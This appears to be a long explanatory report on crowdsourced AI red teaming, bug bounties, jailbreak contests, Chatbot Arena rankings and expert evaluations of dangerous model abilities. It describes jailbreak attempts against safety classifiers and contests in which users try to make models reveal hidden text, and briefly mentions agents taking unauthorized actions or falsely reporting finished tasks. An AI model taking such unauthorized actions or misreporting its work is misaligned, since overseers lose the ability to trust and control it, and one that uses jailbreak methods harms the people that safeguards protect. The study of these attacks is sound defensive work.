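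Users of Crucible, a free online platform from the security company Dreadnode, try to make AI systems reveal hidden text, and a program rather than a judge checks whether they have succeeded. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698, or 18 percent of the total. Some 41.1 percent of users never solved a challenge.

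Only 1.97 percent of attempts succeeded, but by persisting, users eventually solved 48.8 percent of the challenges they tried. One extremely hard challenge, which drew 55,201 attempts and almost no successes, greatly lowered the success rate per attempt. Without it, about 2.6 percent of attempts would have succeeded.

These results look more like the work of a few persistent and sometimes gifted people than of a crowd. An open call can still be the best way to find such people. A company that recruited only security professionals would have missed the Melbourne lawyer. As in Foldit, a contest can be useful even if most participants find nothing.

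The published totals can't show whether the less active majority added anything new. In the March 2026 results, the people outside the top 50 had about 1,000 successes. Organizers could check by counting the weaknesses that only these people found. If there were none, a small paid team would probably have done just as well.

### People and automated attackers

Mulla and colleagues also compared typing attacks by hand with using software to send them. Users solved 69.5 percent of the challenges on which they used automation and 47.6 percent of those they worked on entirely by hand. They used automation in only 347 of the roughly 6,600 cases in which a user tried a challenge, and in 187 of those 347 they also worked partly by hand.

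Users chose their own method, so the comparison doesn't show that automation caused the difference. People who can write an attack program probably know more about security and are more determined than the average visitor. Automated sessions also averaged 473 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. The researchers initially labeled any session with ten or fewer attempts as manual, so someone who gave up after three tries would normally have counted as a failure of the manual method.

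Other choices biased the comparison against automation. People who could solve an easy challenge in two minutes had no reason to write a program, so participants used automation more on hard challenges. This also helps explain why manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that they probably mislabeled some manual sessions as automated. They recommend having people come up with promising ideas and then using software to try many variations. That is sensible advice, but only an experiment that assigned the method at random could show how much people and software each contribute.

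Most of Crucible's data come from 2024, and automated attackers have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models, because existing red-teaming methods could not keep up with the need for testing. OpenAI calls it a strong red-teamer. Human testers may still be needed, because a program can find many weaknesses and still miss the ones that a person would notice.

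Gray Swan's *Latest News* summarizes a December 2025 study with Stanford University in which AI agents did better than most human security professionals at *penetration testing*, at a fraction of the cost. Penetration testing means trying to break into an organization's computer systems with its permission. It requires different skills from making an AI agent misbehave, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it does weaken the case for recruiting beginners simply to produce more attacks.

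A fair comparison would give people and programs the same agents, the same number of attempts and the same judge. It would count the distinct weaknesses each group found, along with the cost. Contests are not designed for this. The spring 2025 rules banned automation altogether. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a weekly practice contest, lets participants use AI to help write their attacks but bans scripts that send them. The more participants rely on AI help, the less their results show about what people can do alone.

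### The October 2026 relaunch

On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with a competition offering $300,000 in prizes, its largest yet. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the competition. Kahn reports that Gray Swan relaunched the platform partly because the work was getting harder. In 2024, clever participants could usually beat even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Models now resist more attacks, and agents are more complicated to test, so participants need more technical skill.

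Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The community has about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people involved. He thinks an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new platform offers beginners easier challenges and training certificates. However, he gave no figures on how many beginners improve, and Gray Swan has an interest in being optimistic about them because it needs a steady supply of testers.

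The November 2026 contest suggests that attracting participants is easier than getting results from them. Only 1,179 of its 4,508 participants (26 percent) had any success in the twelve days, although participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each. Success rates per message ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan invites some of the best performers in its public contests to do paid work testing its clients' systems. It also runs private contests for AI companies, for which it vets participants and requires them to sign nondisclosure agreements. Some of these contests involve versions of models without their usual safeguards, and Gray Swan doesn't make those versions available to the public.

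## Bug bounties for software and for AI models

Gray Swan's contests end after days or weeks, but a bug bounty can stay open for years. Netscape, an early web browser company, started the first bug bounties in 1995, according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023). Google, Apple and the US Department of Defense now run their own, and AI companies have adapted the idea to look for failures in their models. Software bounties have the longer record, which shows the drawbacks of letting anyone take part.

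### From report to repair

A company first publishes the bounty's *scope*, which lists the products people may test, the kinds of fault it will pay for and the maximum reward for each. Someone who finds a fault sends in a report that explains how to reproduce it. Staff then *triage* the report, checking whether the fault is real, serious and within the scope, and whether somebody has already reported it. Usually only the first person to report a fault gets paid. Engineers then repair the fault.

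Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, describe how Google, their employer, handles bug reports. Security engineers rate each report for quality, severity and impact, and pass any real problems to the teams responsible for the product. Most reports don't lead to a bug. Many other companies use a platform such as HackerOne, which connects them with people looking for bugs and can triage the reports.

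Triage involves judgment, and reviewers are not always consistent. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) analyzed 9,942 publicly disclosed reports from 316 programs and found that reviewers sometimes reached different verdicts on nearly identical reports. They also slightly favored people with better reputations. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and the disclosed reports may not be typical because companies choose which ones to disclose.

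### Who finds the bugs

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied payments from 35 public HackerOne programs in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). Most people found few bugs in a program, and a few people found many. Among the more productive people, the share who found more than x bugs fell roughly in proportion to 1/x^1.63, so for every 43 people who found more than five bugs, about one found more than fifty.

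Programs with more participants also found disproportionately more bugs. The number of bugs grew roughly as h^1.10, where h is the number of participants, so a program with twice as many people found about 2.14 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues explain this by the variety of people's skills and ways of thinking. Each person soon finds the bugs that their approach can reveal, and finding more takes someone with a different approach. The researchers therefore advise companies to spend more on recruiting newcomers than on keeping people who have already done well.

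This comparison can't show that recruiting more people causes a company to find more bugs, because a large, popular product probably contains more bugs and also attracts more people. The data also come from payments, so they appear to leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. A hundred extra beginners might add much less than the formula implies.

Google's experience suggests that much of the value of newcomers comes from a few skilled ones. In July 2024 the company raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Over the next six months, it received an average of 4.7 exceptional-quality bug reports a month, up from 1.5. Two Google programs that had not raised their rewards saw no significant change, which makes it more likely that the higher rewards caused the increase. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but more of them were highly productive.

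Wang and colleagues think bounties attract two kinds of people. Professionals earn much of their income from finding bugs and go where the pay is best. "Incidental" researchers, who make up most of the participants, come across a bug while using a product and respond little to higher pay. Some may be novices, but Google's data don't include people's training, and an experienced programmer can find a bug by accident too.

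### The cost of a valid finding

The share of valid reports varies widely. According to SecurityBrief, HackerOne's 2025 figures show that fully automated AI agents filed more than 560 valid reports, with a success rate of 49 percent. The software company Elastic (2026), which used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, says its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close as not applicable or merely informative.

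The average checking time per valid finding is the time needed to check one report divided by the share of reports that are valid. In the table, which uses invented numbers, checking a report takes an hour, and at first 5 percent of reports are valid.

| Situation | Reports | Valid findings accepted | Hours of checking | Hours per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal volume | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
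| Three times the volume, no more valid reports | 3,000 | 50 | 3,000 | 60 |
| The same, with a quick first check | 3,000 | 45 | 935 | 21 |

If the number of reports triples and the staff still have 1,000 hours, they can read only a third of the reports. Unless they can tell which to read first, they will read only about 17 of the 50 valid ones, and a report of a serious fault could go unread for months.

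The quick check in the last row takes six minutes per report, or 300 hours in total. It rejects 80 percent of the invalid reports but also 10 percent of the valid ones, leaving 635 reports for a full check. The cost per finding falls almost to its original level, but the company misses five real faults, possibly including the most dangerous one.

People who send AI-written bug reports can profit even when nearly all the reports are worthless. Suppose a report costs a few cents to generate and one in 200 earns $500. The sender then receives an average of $2.50 per report, while the company, taking an hour to review each one, spends 200 hours to find the one worth paying for.

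### The flood of AI-written reports

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, tried several ways to deter bad bug reports, according to LWN. First, a form asked people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans were ineffective because people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. In etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, Stenberg said the aim was to remove some of the incentive to send bad reports.

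Stenberg did not object to all AI-assisted work, and according to the same interview, quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Superthread also closed its bounty program, and Winston AI temporarily closed its public bounty, according to Splunk.

*Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), by HackerOne's operations chief, describes the surge across the company's platform. Reports in the third quarter of 2026 were up 130 percent on a year earlier. Lee dates the start of "AI-driven volume" to February 2026 and labels January "human-only," which can't be right for every project, since AI-generated reports had led curl to give up its bug bounty by then. Public programs were affected more than private ones. Programs that cover open-source code received especially many reports, partly because several people ran AI tools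 on the same code and reported the same faults.

HackerOne has responded in three main ways:

- People must verify their identity before they can submit to a paid bounty. This makes it harder to return under a new name after a ban, which was curl's problem.
- Companies can set minimum requirements for who may submit, based partly on a person's record.
- AI agents close clear cases of spam, duplicates and irrelevant reports. They handle close to half of all reports, and a person looks again if the sender comments on the decision.

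Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simple cases, and that the proportion of useful reports is improving. But Lee doesn't say how many reports are valid or how many of those the agents wrongly close, so outsiders can't work out whether a valid finding now costs more or less than before. HackerOne sells triage, so it has an interest in presenting its system as a success.

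Requiring a minimum track record keeps out many bad reports, but also the newcomers whom Maillart and colleagues want companies to recruit. If reviewers already favor people with good reputations, newcomers' disadvantage could grow over time. Lee says HackerOne also uses its data to look for promising new researchers. A simpler compromise would be to limit each newcomer to one report under review at a time until one proves valid.

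Another approach is to make senders do more of the checking. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* describes an AI tool, made by the company XBOW, that reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. The tool uses ordinary programs to confirm each finding, because language models are unreliable at judging whether a vulnerability is real. AI has made it much easier for non-experts to write a convincing report, but a beginner who pastes an AI's answer into one lacks the knowledge to confirm it and may not realize that it needs confirming.

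### Anthropic's invited and open tests

Bounties for AI models often ask for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. This requirement excludes many trivial submissions, such as a single lucky answer. In 2024 Anthropic ran an invitation-only program that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could defeat a prototype of its *constitutional classifiers*, separate filters that block requests and answers about weapons of mass destruction. In February 2025 the company gave the public a week to attack a system protected by these filters. The table combines figures from Anthropic's announcement and its research paper, both titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

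| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 405 people invited from 800 applications | Open to anyone |
| Participants | About 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours of work | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| People who got answers to all the questions | Not reported | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1, plus 1 borderline case |
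| Prize money | Up to $15,000 offered | $55,000 paid |

The open crowd had more success than the invited one, but the two groups worked under different conditions. The prototype that the invited group attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical, which probably made it harder to beat, and the public apparently attacked an updated version. The public also had fewer questions to get through.

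Chance could also explain the result. If the two systems and the two groups had been equally good, and people found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, the invited group would still have found none in 4,720 hours about 28 percent of the time (e^(−4,720/3,700) = 0.28). The hours are also uncertain. The paper's plausible range for the invited group is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the estimate is based on fewer than 60 paid survey responses.

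The count of 339 participants may leave out many people who never passed the first question, because Anthropic also gives 339 as the number who passed it. If so, the share of entrants who passed all eight questions was lower than 1.2 percent (4 in 339).

Even so, the demonstration was useful. No one beat the system in the first five days, and all four successes came in the last two, so a test lasting an afternoon would have found nothing. An automatic grader compared each answer with one from an unprotected model, and Anthropic later found that rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26 percent of the verdicts. The prizes came to about $15 per hour of testing, although 335 of the 339 people received nothing and the figure excludes Anthropic's staff. Anthropic published the winners' names but not their occupations, so the result doesn't show whether any were novices.

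Anthropic's next bounty, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), was again by invitation. It offered up to $25,000 and sought experienced red teamers or people who had already shown skill at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic said it limited entry so that it could give timely feedback. The company also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks seen on social media, which people can submit without any skill at attacking models.

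### OpenAI's private and public bounties

OpenAI has kept its biology bounties private from the start. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks, to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry. It invited trusted specialists and reviewed applications from others. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated the offer for a newer model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the prize at $25,000 but reduced the questions to five.

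In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a nondisclosure agreement if OpenAI accepts them. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won. It may have raised the reward because the safeguards had become harder to beat, or only because it wanted more people to try.

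OpenAI lets anyone look for less dangerous problems. In March 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for ways of abusing its products that could cause real harm, even if they aren't conventional security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's November 2026 changes applied to its bounty for security faults. Exceptional critical findings can now earn up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Schock (2026), in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*, puts the maximum before bonuses at $100,000, or $30,000 for an ordinary critical fault in a main product such as ChatGPT. Temporary campaigns will pay extra for faults in new features, and a five-level loyalty scheme will reward regular contributors.

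Maillart and colleagues recommended temporary increases of this kind, because discoveries in a program peak soon after launch and major updates create new faults to find. The loyalty scheme goes against their advice to put newcomers first, but if Google's experience is a guide, the larger rewards may attract a few highly skilled newcomers anyway. At the same time, OpenAI announced that researchers from a security firm, Cathedral, would also work with its own staff and use its models to test its defenses.

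### What screening protects and what it costs

Companies have reason to screen people before a test involving biological or chemical weapons. A successful attack could give the attacker dangerous information, and a published method could help others until the company repairs the weakness. Some tests also give participants access to unreleased safeguards. Vetting and nondisclosure agreements reduce these risks, but an accepted participant could still break the agreement.

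Screening also saves time, because staff have fewer submissions to answer, but it doesn't guarantee commitment. Anthropic chose its 405 invitees partly for the time they could give, and fewer than half became active. Some people may also join to use a model for free. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which reports a later round of testing, counted queries only from users whose requests the filters blocked more than 5 percent of the time, because the others might not have been attacking the system.

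The main drawback of private bounties is a smaller and less varied group of testers. Maillart and colleagues warn that selecting participants for private programs is expensive and shrinks the pool. An application that asks for affiliation and experience favors people with conventional careers, and might have put off someone like the lawyer who led Gray Swan's leaderboard. Because of this screening, private bounties also can't show what untrained people can do. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning from the failures or judging how thorough the test was.

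Organizers can avoid some of this loss by choosing safer targets. Anthropic's invited bounty used questions whose answers would not be hazardous if they spread. A company could let anyone enter a first round on harmless forbidden topics, as NIST did with television spoilers, then vet only the best performers before giving them dangerous topics. People who do well on harmless topics may still not know enough biology to tell whether a dangerous answer is correct, so the second round would need an expert or a reliable automatic grader.

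### One form for many recipients

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model outside any contest may not know where to report it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. They found five problems:

- Reporters have trouble finding the right channel and learning what will happen to their report.
- Systems accept different kinds of problems and classify them differently.
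- Some forms ask for too much, and others miss details that developers need. The number of fields ranged from 7 to 53.
- Organizations rarely pass reports on, even when the same flaw affects several companies' models.
- Few systems explain how to report material that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse images. Only one of the 12 gave guidance on this, and a well-meaning reporter who attaches the evidence could break the law.

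Reporters wanted short forms, while developers wanted details such as the model's version and whether the reporter had used it through a website or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues designed their proposed system, FLARE-AI, to meet both needs. Reporters first say what kind of problem they have found, then see only the relevant questions. Six fields are compulsory. Reporters can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security centers and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop FLARE-AI.

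A single form for sending a report to several organizations would save reporters a lot of repeated work, but it wouldn't settle who checks the reports. If someone sends an invalid report to five organizations and each spends an hour checking it, they waste five hours instead of one. They could avoid this by sharing the result of the first check. An easier form could also attract more AI-written reports, although standard fields should make duplicates easier to spot.

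Red teamers and security researchers tried the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. Their feedback can show whether experienced people find it convenient. It would take a separate test with ordinary users to learn whether a parent could use it to report a homework helper that gets fractions wrong.

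## Judging AI answers: Chatbot Arena and paid raters

Visitors to Chatbot Arena only have to say which of two AI answers they like better, whereas a parent who reports a flaw in a homework helper has to document it. Researchers from Berkeley and two other Californian universities opened the website in April 2023. It is now a company called Arena, and Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. The votes measure only which answers users prefer, and those are not always the best ones, but many people treat the resulting ranking as a guide to which AI model is best.

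### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad," and only then learns which models wrote them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get so many people to apply the same grading standard.

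Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that face stronger opponents. Arena therefore uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a score and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters. On the 400-point scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is A's score minus B's. If A leads by 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56, or 64 percent, of the votes that name a winner. A computer looks for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely.

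The method can compare two models even if no one has judged them side by side. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200 and should beat it 76 percent of the time. This works only if people's preferences are consistent across the three pairs.

Small differences in score mean very little. In the ranking for the third week of November 2026, reported in 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and another Gemini model shared 18th place with 1,490. By the formula, the leader would win only 55 percent of its votes against that model. The models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of one another. Their order could easily be due to chance, since in September 凤凰网 gave the leading model's margin of error as 5 points either way, after 27,189 votes.

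### How the founders checked the votes

Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley, whom they call experts, to re-judge a random sample of 160 battles. Each battle compared GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, with one of two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. The table shows how often the judges agreed.

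| Judges compared | Battles against Llama 2 13B | Battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Arena users and first student | 73% | 74% |
| Arena users and second student | 78% | 83% |
| The two students | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-4 and each student | 79% and 81% | 76% and 79% |

The founders conclude that the votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles, which makes high agreement easy to reach. The first student preferred it to Llama 2 about 89 percent of the time, so, leaving ties aside, someone who always picked GPT-4 Turbo without reading anything would have agreed with that student more often than the real users did.

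Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between users and students to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The users also saw less difference between the models. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 81 percent of the wins against Llama 2, which corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, while the first student's 89 percent corresponds to about 370. Random mistakes have this effect because they push every win rate toward 50 percent, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order. Mistakes that favor one kind of answer are more serious because they can put the wrong model first.

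### Length, formatting and cheerfulness

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang looked for preferences of this kind by adding measures of style to the Bradley-Terry calculation. For each battle, they recorded the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. They divided the difference in length by the combined length, so 40 words against 20 counts as a difference of 0.33, while 520 words against 500 counts as only 0.02. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the calculation attributes those wins to length instead of to the model.

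After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two smaller models, fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. However, a long answer may win because it contains a useful explanation, in which case the correction penalizes real quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomized trials, which could, for example, show people long and short versions of the same answer.

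Arena later studied tone in the same way, using an AI model to classify answers from "very negative" to "very positive." Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. The formula predicts a 64 percent win rate for a model with a 100-point lead, and in November 2026 only 37 points separated first place from 18th. The comparison is rough, because models that write cheerfully may also be better in other ways. Tone is also an imperfect measure of flattery, because the analysis would label an answer neutral even if it calmly agreed with everything the user believes.

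Even the position of an answer can affect how people vote. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats with a single model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), people in these battles favored the answer on the left, much as Galaxy Zoo's volunteers favored anticlockwise spirals. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now corrects for both biases.

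### Testing many versions and keeping the best

In April 2025, the leaderboard included a version of Meta's new Llama 4 that wasn't available to the public. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This version ranked lower when Arena controlled for tone.

Three weeks later, a group led by researchers at the AI company Cohere published a broader criticism. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private model versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. Companies could test many versions, release the one that did best and leave the other scores unpublished.

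This can raise a company's score in two ways. The first is luck. If a company enters 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the two margins of error overlap, so the difference could easily be chance, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from such differences.

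*The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena disagree about how much testing several versions of a model raises its score, and Arena has the better argument. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the simulation uses an arbitrary amount of variation between versions. It estimates that the highest score after 50 tests of 3,000 votes each is only about 11 points too high, and that the excess disappears as new people vote on the released model.

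The other way is to find the version that voters like best, and new votes don't remove this advantage. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, although chance may explain part of that gap. Arena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model, but the version its voters like best may just be the one with the longest or most cheerful answers. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply didn't address this incentive to game the ranking.

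Companies also learn from the questions people ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data on the site. When they replaced 70 percent of a model's fine-tuning data with Arena data, its win rate on a test built from Arena-style questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena points out that the test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain with human voters could differ.

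Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and Arena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. That business reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026).

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to a few private versions at a time. Arena agreed to less, saying it would state explicitly that any company may test several versions and would mark models it had retired. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

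### How few votes it takes

When scores are this close, a few votes can decide the order. A 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, cited in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), found that removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first.

Cheating would not take many extra votes. If a model had won half of its 27,000 votes, about 160 more in its favor would raise its score by 2 points, enough to move it from tenth place to seventh in the November ranking. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote and discards conversations that mention them, but a cheater might learn to recognize a model by its style.

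Chiang and colleagues built a detector for suspicious voters that compares each person's votes with other people's votes on the same pairs of models. They tested it on 25 ordinary users and 25 abnormal ones, such as people who had typed "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it wrongly flagged one ordinary user but missed 12 of the abnormal ones. A cheater who asked sensible questions and voted honestly most of the time would probably be harder to catch.

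### Standards that rise over time

Whether people compare answers or score them matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models that had not changed during that time. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent.

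The models were the same, so the people or their questions must have changed. Chen and colleagues found the increase in every major language, after controlling for question difficulty, and among voters they could follow over time. They conclude that people became harder to please as better models appeared. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so people had become less satisfied with both answers but still agreed as often on which was better.

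An organizer who asks raters whether a reply is "acceptable" could therefore see a model's score fall even though the model has not changed. Chen and colleagues recommend mixing in answers from an old, unchanged model, because if the ratings of those answers fall too, the raters' standards have changed.

### When professionals rank the systems differently

Machine translation has a longer history of paying people to rate AI output, including a clear case in which a crowd ranked systems in the wrong order. Crowd workers had rated the leading translation systems of 2020 at WMT, a yearly competition. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators reassess the top systems' output in two language pairs. The professionals could see the whole document, and they identified specific errors instead of giving an overall impression.

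The professionals' ranking differed substantially from the crowd's. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine translations, a preference missing from the crowd's ranking. Some automatic scoring programs did better than the crowd workers. The professionals differed from the crowd in their training, the text they saw and the method they used, so the study can't show how much each difference affected the rankings.

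Seeing the whole document probably mattered. The Finnish word *hän* can mean "he" or "she," so if an article about a female doctor is translated with "He arrived late," a rater who sees only that sentence will find nothing wrong with it. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) raises this problem and also points out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers tested older, weaker systems. Those systems made so many obvious mistakes that almost anyone could tell which translation was better. Once the obvious mistakes are gone, the rest are harder for untrained people to notice.

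Collecting more votes would not have removed the difference. Suppose 60 percent of crowd workers prefer the more fluent of two translations, while professionals prefer the other because it is more accurate. Increasing the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 would shrink the margin of error on the 60 percent from about 10 points either way to about 1, but the crowd's preference would still differ from the professionals' because the crowd workers share the same error.

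Giving the crowd the missing information, such as the rest of the document or a list of facts to check, might close some of the gap. The part that depends on knowing both languages well would remain.

### What people prefer, what offends them and what is true

Organizers ask raters three kinds of question, and a crowd's answer has a different standing for each.

People can't be wrong about which answer they prefer, so a crowd's votes are a valid measure of preference if the crowd represents the people in question. Arena's crowd may not, since Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and 77 percent of the early conversations were in English. A company designing a chatbot for elderly patients would learn more about their preferences from a few hundred of them than from a million Arena votes.

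People are also the authority on what offends them, but a majority vote can hide offense felt by a small group. Suppose an answer insults a group that makes up 5 percent of a representative panel. Everyone in that group finds it offensive, as do 10 percent of the others. Only 14.5 percent of the panel then calls it offensive, so a majority vote would label it harmless. The organizer should report the share of each group that found the answer offensive. Judging such answers can also take local knowledge, as Singapore's organizers found.

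A representative crowd can usefully show how many people an error would fool, but someone with the relevant knowledge or a reliable source has to establish that it is an error. Surge AI, which sells human ratings to AI companies, says it disagreed with 52 percent of 500 Arena votes it examined, and gives examples of users choosing a false answer over a correct one. The company has a commercial interest in making free votes look bad, so the percentage deserves little weight, but its examples fit the finding by Arena's founders that users overlook factual errors.

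Judgments about red teaming can involve all three questions at once. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Anthropic, 2022), an early study with crowdworkers, collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. Models trained on people's preferences became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no such trend. The harmful answers ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical content. Reviewers can usually agree that an answer contains a slur, but they have more room to disagree about a polite answer that helps someone mislead a landlord, because they first have to decide when help becomes harmful.

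Having several reviewers read each conversation would reveal such disagreements, but it would also expose more people to disturbing material, because the conversations were written to make a model misbehave. It would also take more time. If reading one attack takes two minutes, one reading of the whole collection takes about 1,300 hours, and three take 3,900. An organizer can reduce the burden by warning reviewers, letting them avoid particular topics, and asking for extra readings only when the first two people disagree.

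### AI judges and human raters

An AI judge costs much less than human raters and spares people from reading the worst material. In the founders' test, GPT-4 agreed with the Berkeley students 76 to 81 percent of the time, about as often as Arena's users did. But every battle included GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 might favor answers from such a closely related model. The test also has the same weakness as before, because a judge that always chose GPT-4 Turbo would have agreed with the students often.

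Later research suggests that AI judges share some of the crowd's faults. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to compare answers with deliberate flaws, and found a worrying bias in how factual errors affected the ratings. *Style Outweighs Substance*, also from 2025, compared AI judges' preferences with more concrete measures of how well models behave and found no correlation. Replacing human raters with an AI judge could therefore save a company a lot of money, but the judge might still reward the wrong answers.

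These studies used older models as judges. Today's models are much better at checking facts, but an organizer still has to test the particular judge on gold questions that include both fluent answers with serious errors and short, plain answers that are correct.

Arena no longer relies only on votes. Since June 2026 it has ranked AI agents partly by what happens during real tasks, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to correct it. When a command fails, an AI judge decides whether the agent was at fault. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) also lists AutoEvals, launched on July 30, which ranks models with software trained on millions of users' votes. The software can predict what Arena's users would prefer without asking them, but it may also learn their taste for long, cheerful answers. The changelog also lists an Alignment Index, added in October, which measures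 how often agents take unauthorized actions or falsely report that they have finished a task.

On July 14, Arena also introduced a ranking that reflects the factual accuracy of models' answers as well as users' preferences. Investors seem confident in the broader business. Arena raised another $200 million in October, according to the data provider Preqin.

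## Testing for dangerous abilities: expert evaluators and novice participants

Arena's users need no training to say which answer they prefer. Testing whether a model can break into a company's network takes specialists to build the network, run the test and interpret the result. Measuring whether a model would help beginners with dangerous laboratory work takes both specialists and beginners.

### A network with no planted way in

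Zero Energy, the simulated network from AISI's December 2026 test of three OpenAI models, imitates the IT systems of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months.

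AISI first used hacking puzzles adapted from public competitions. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI then began designing its own networks around the risks it wanted to measure. This requires knowing how real companies defend themselves, because a model that can break into a badly defended network may be no threat to a well-defended one.

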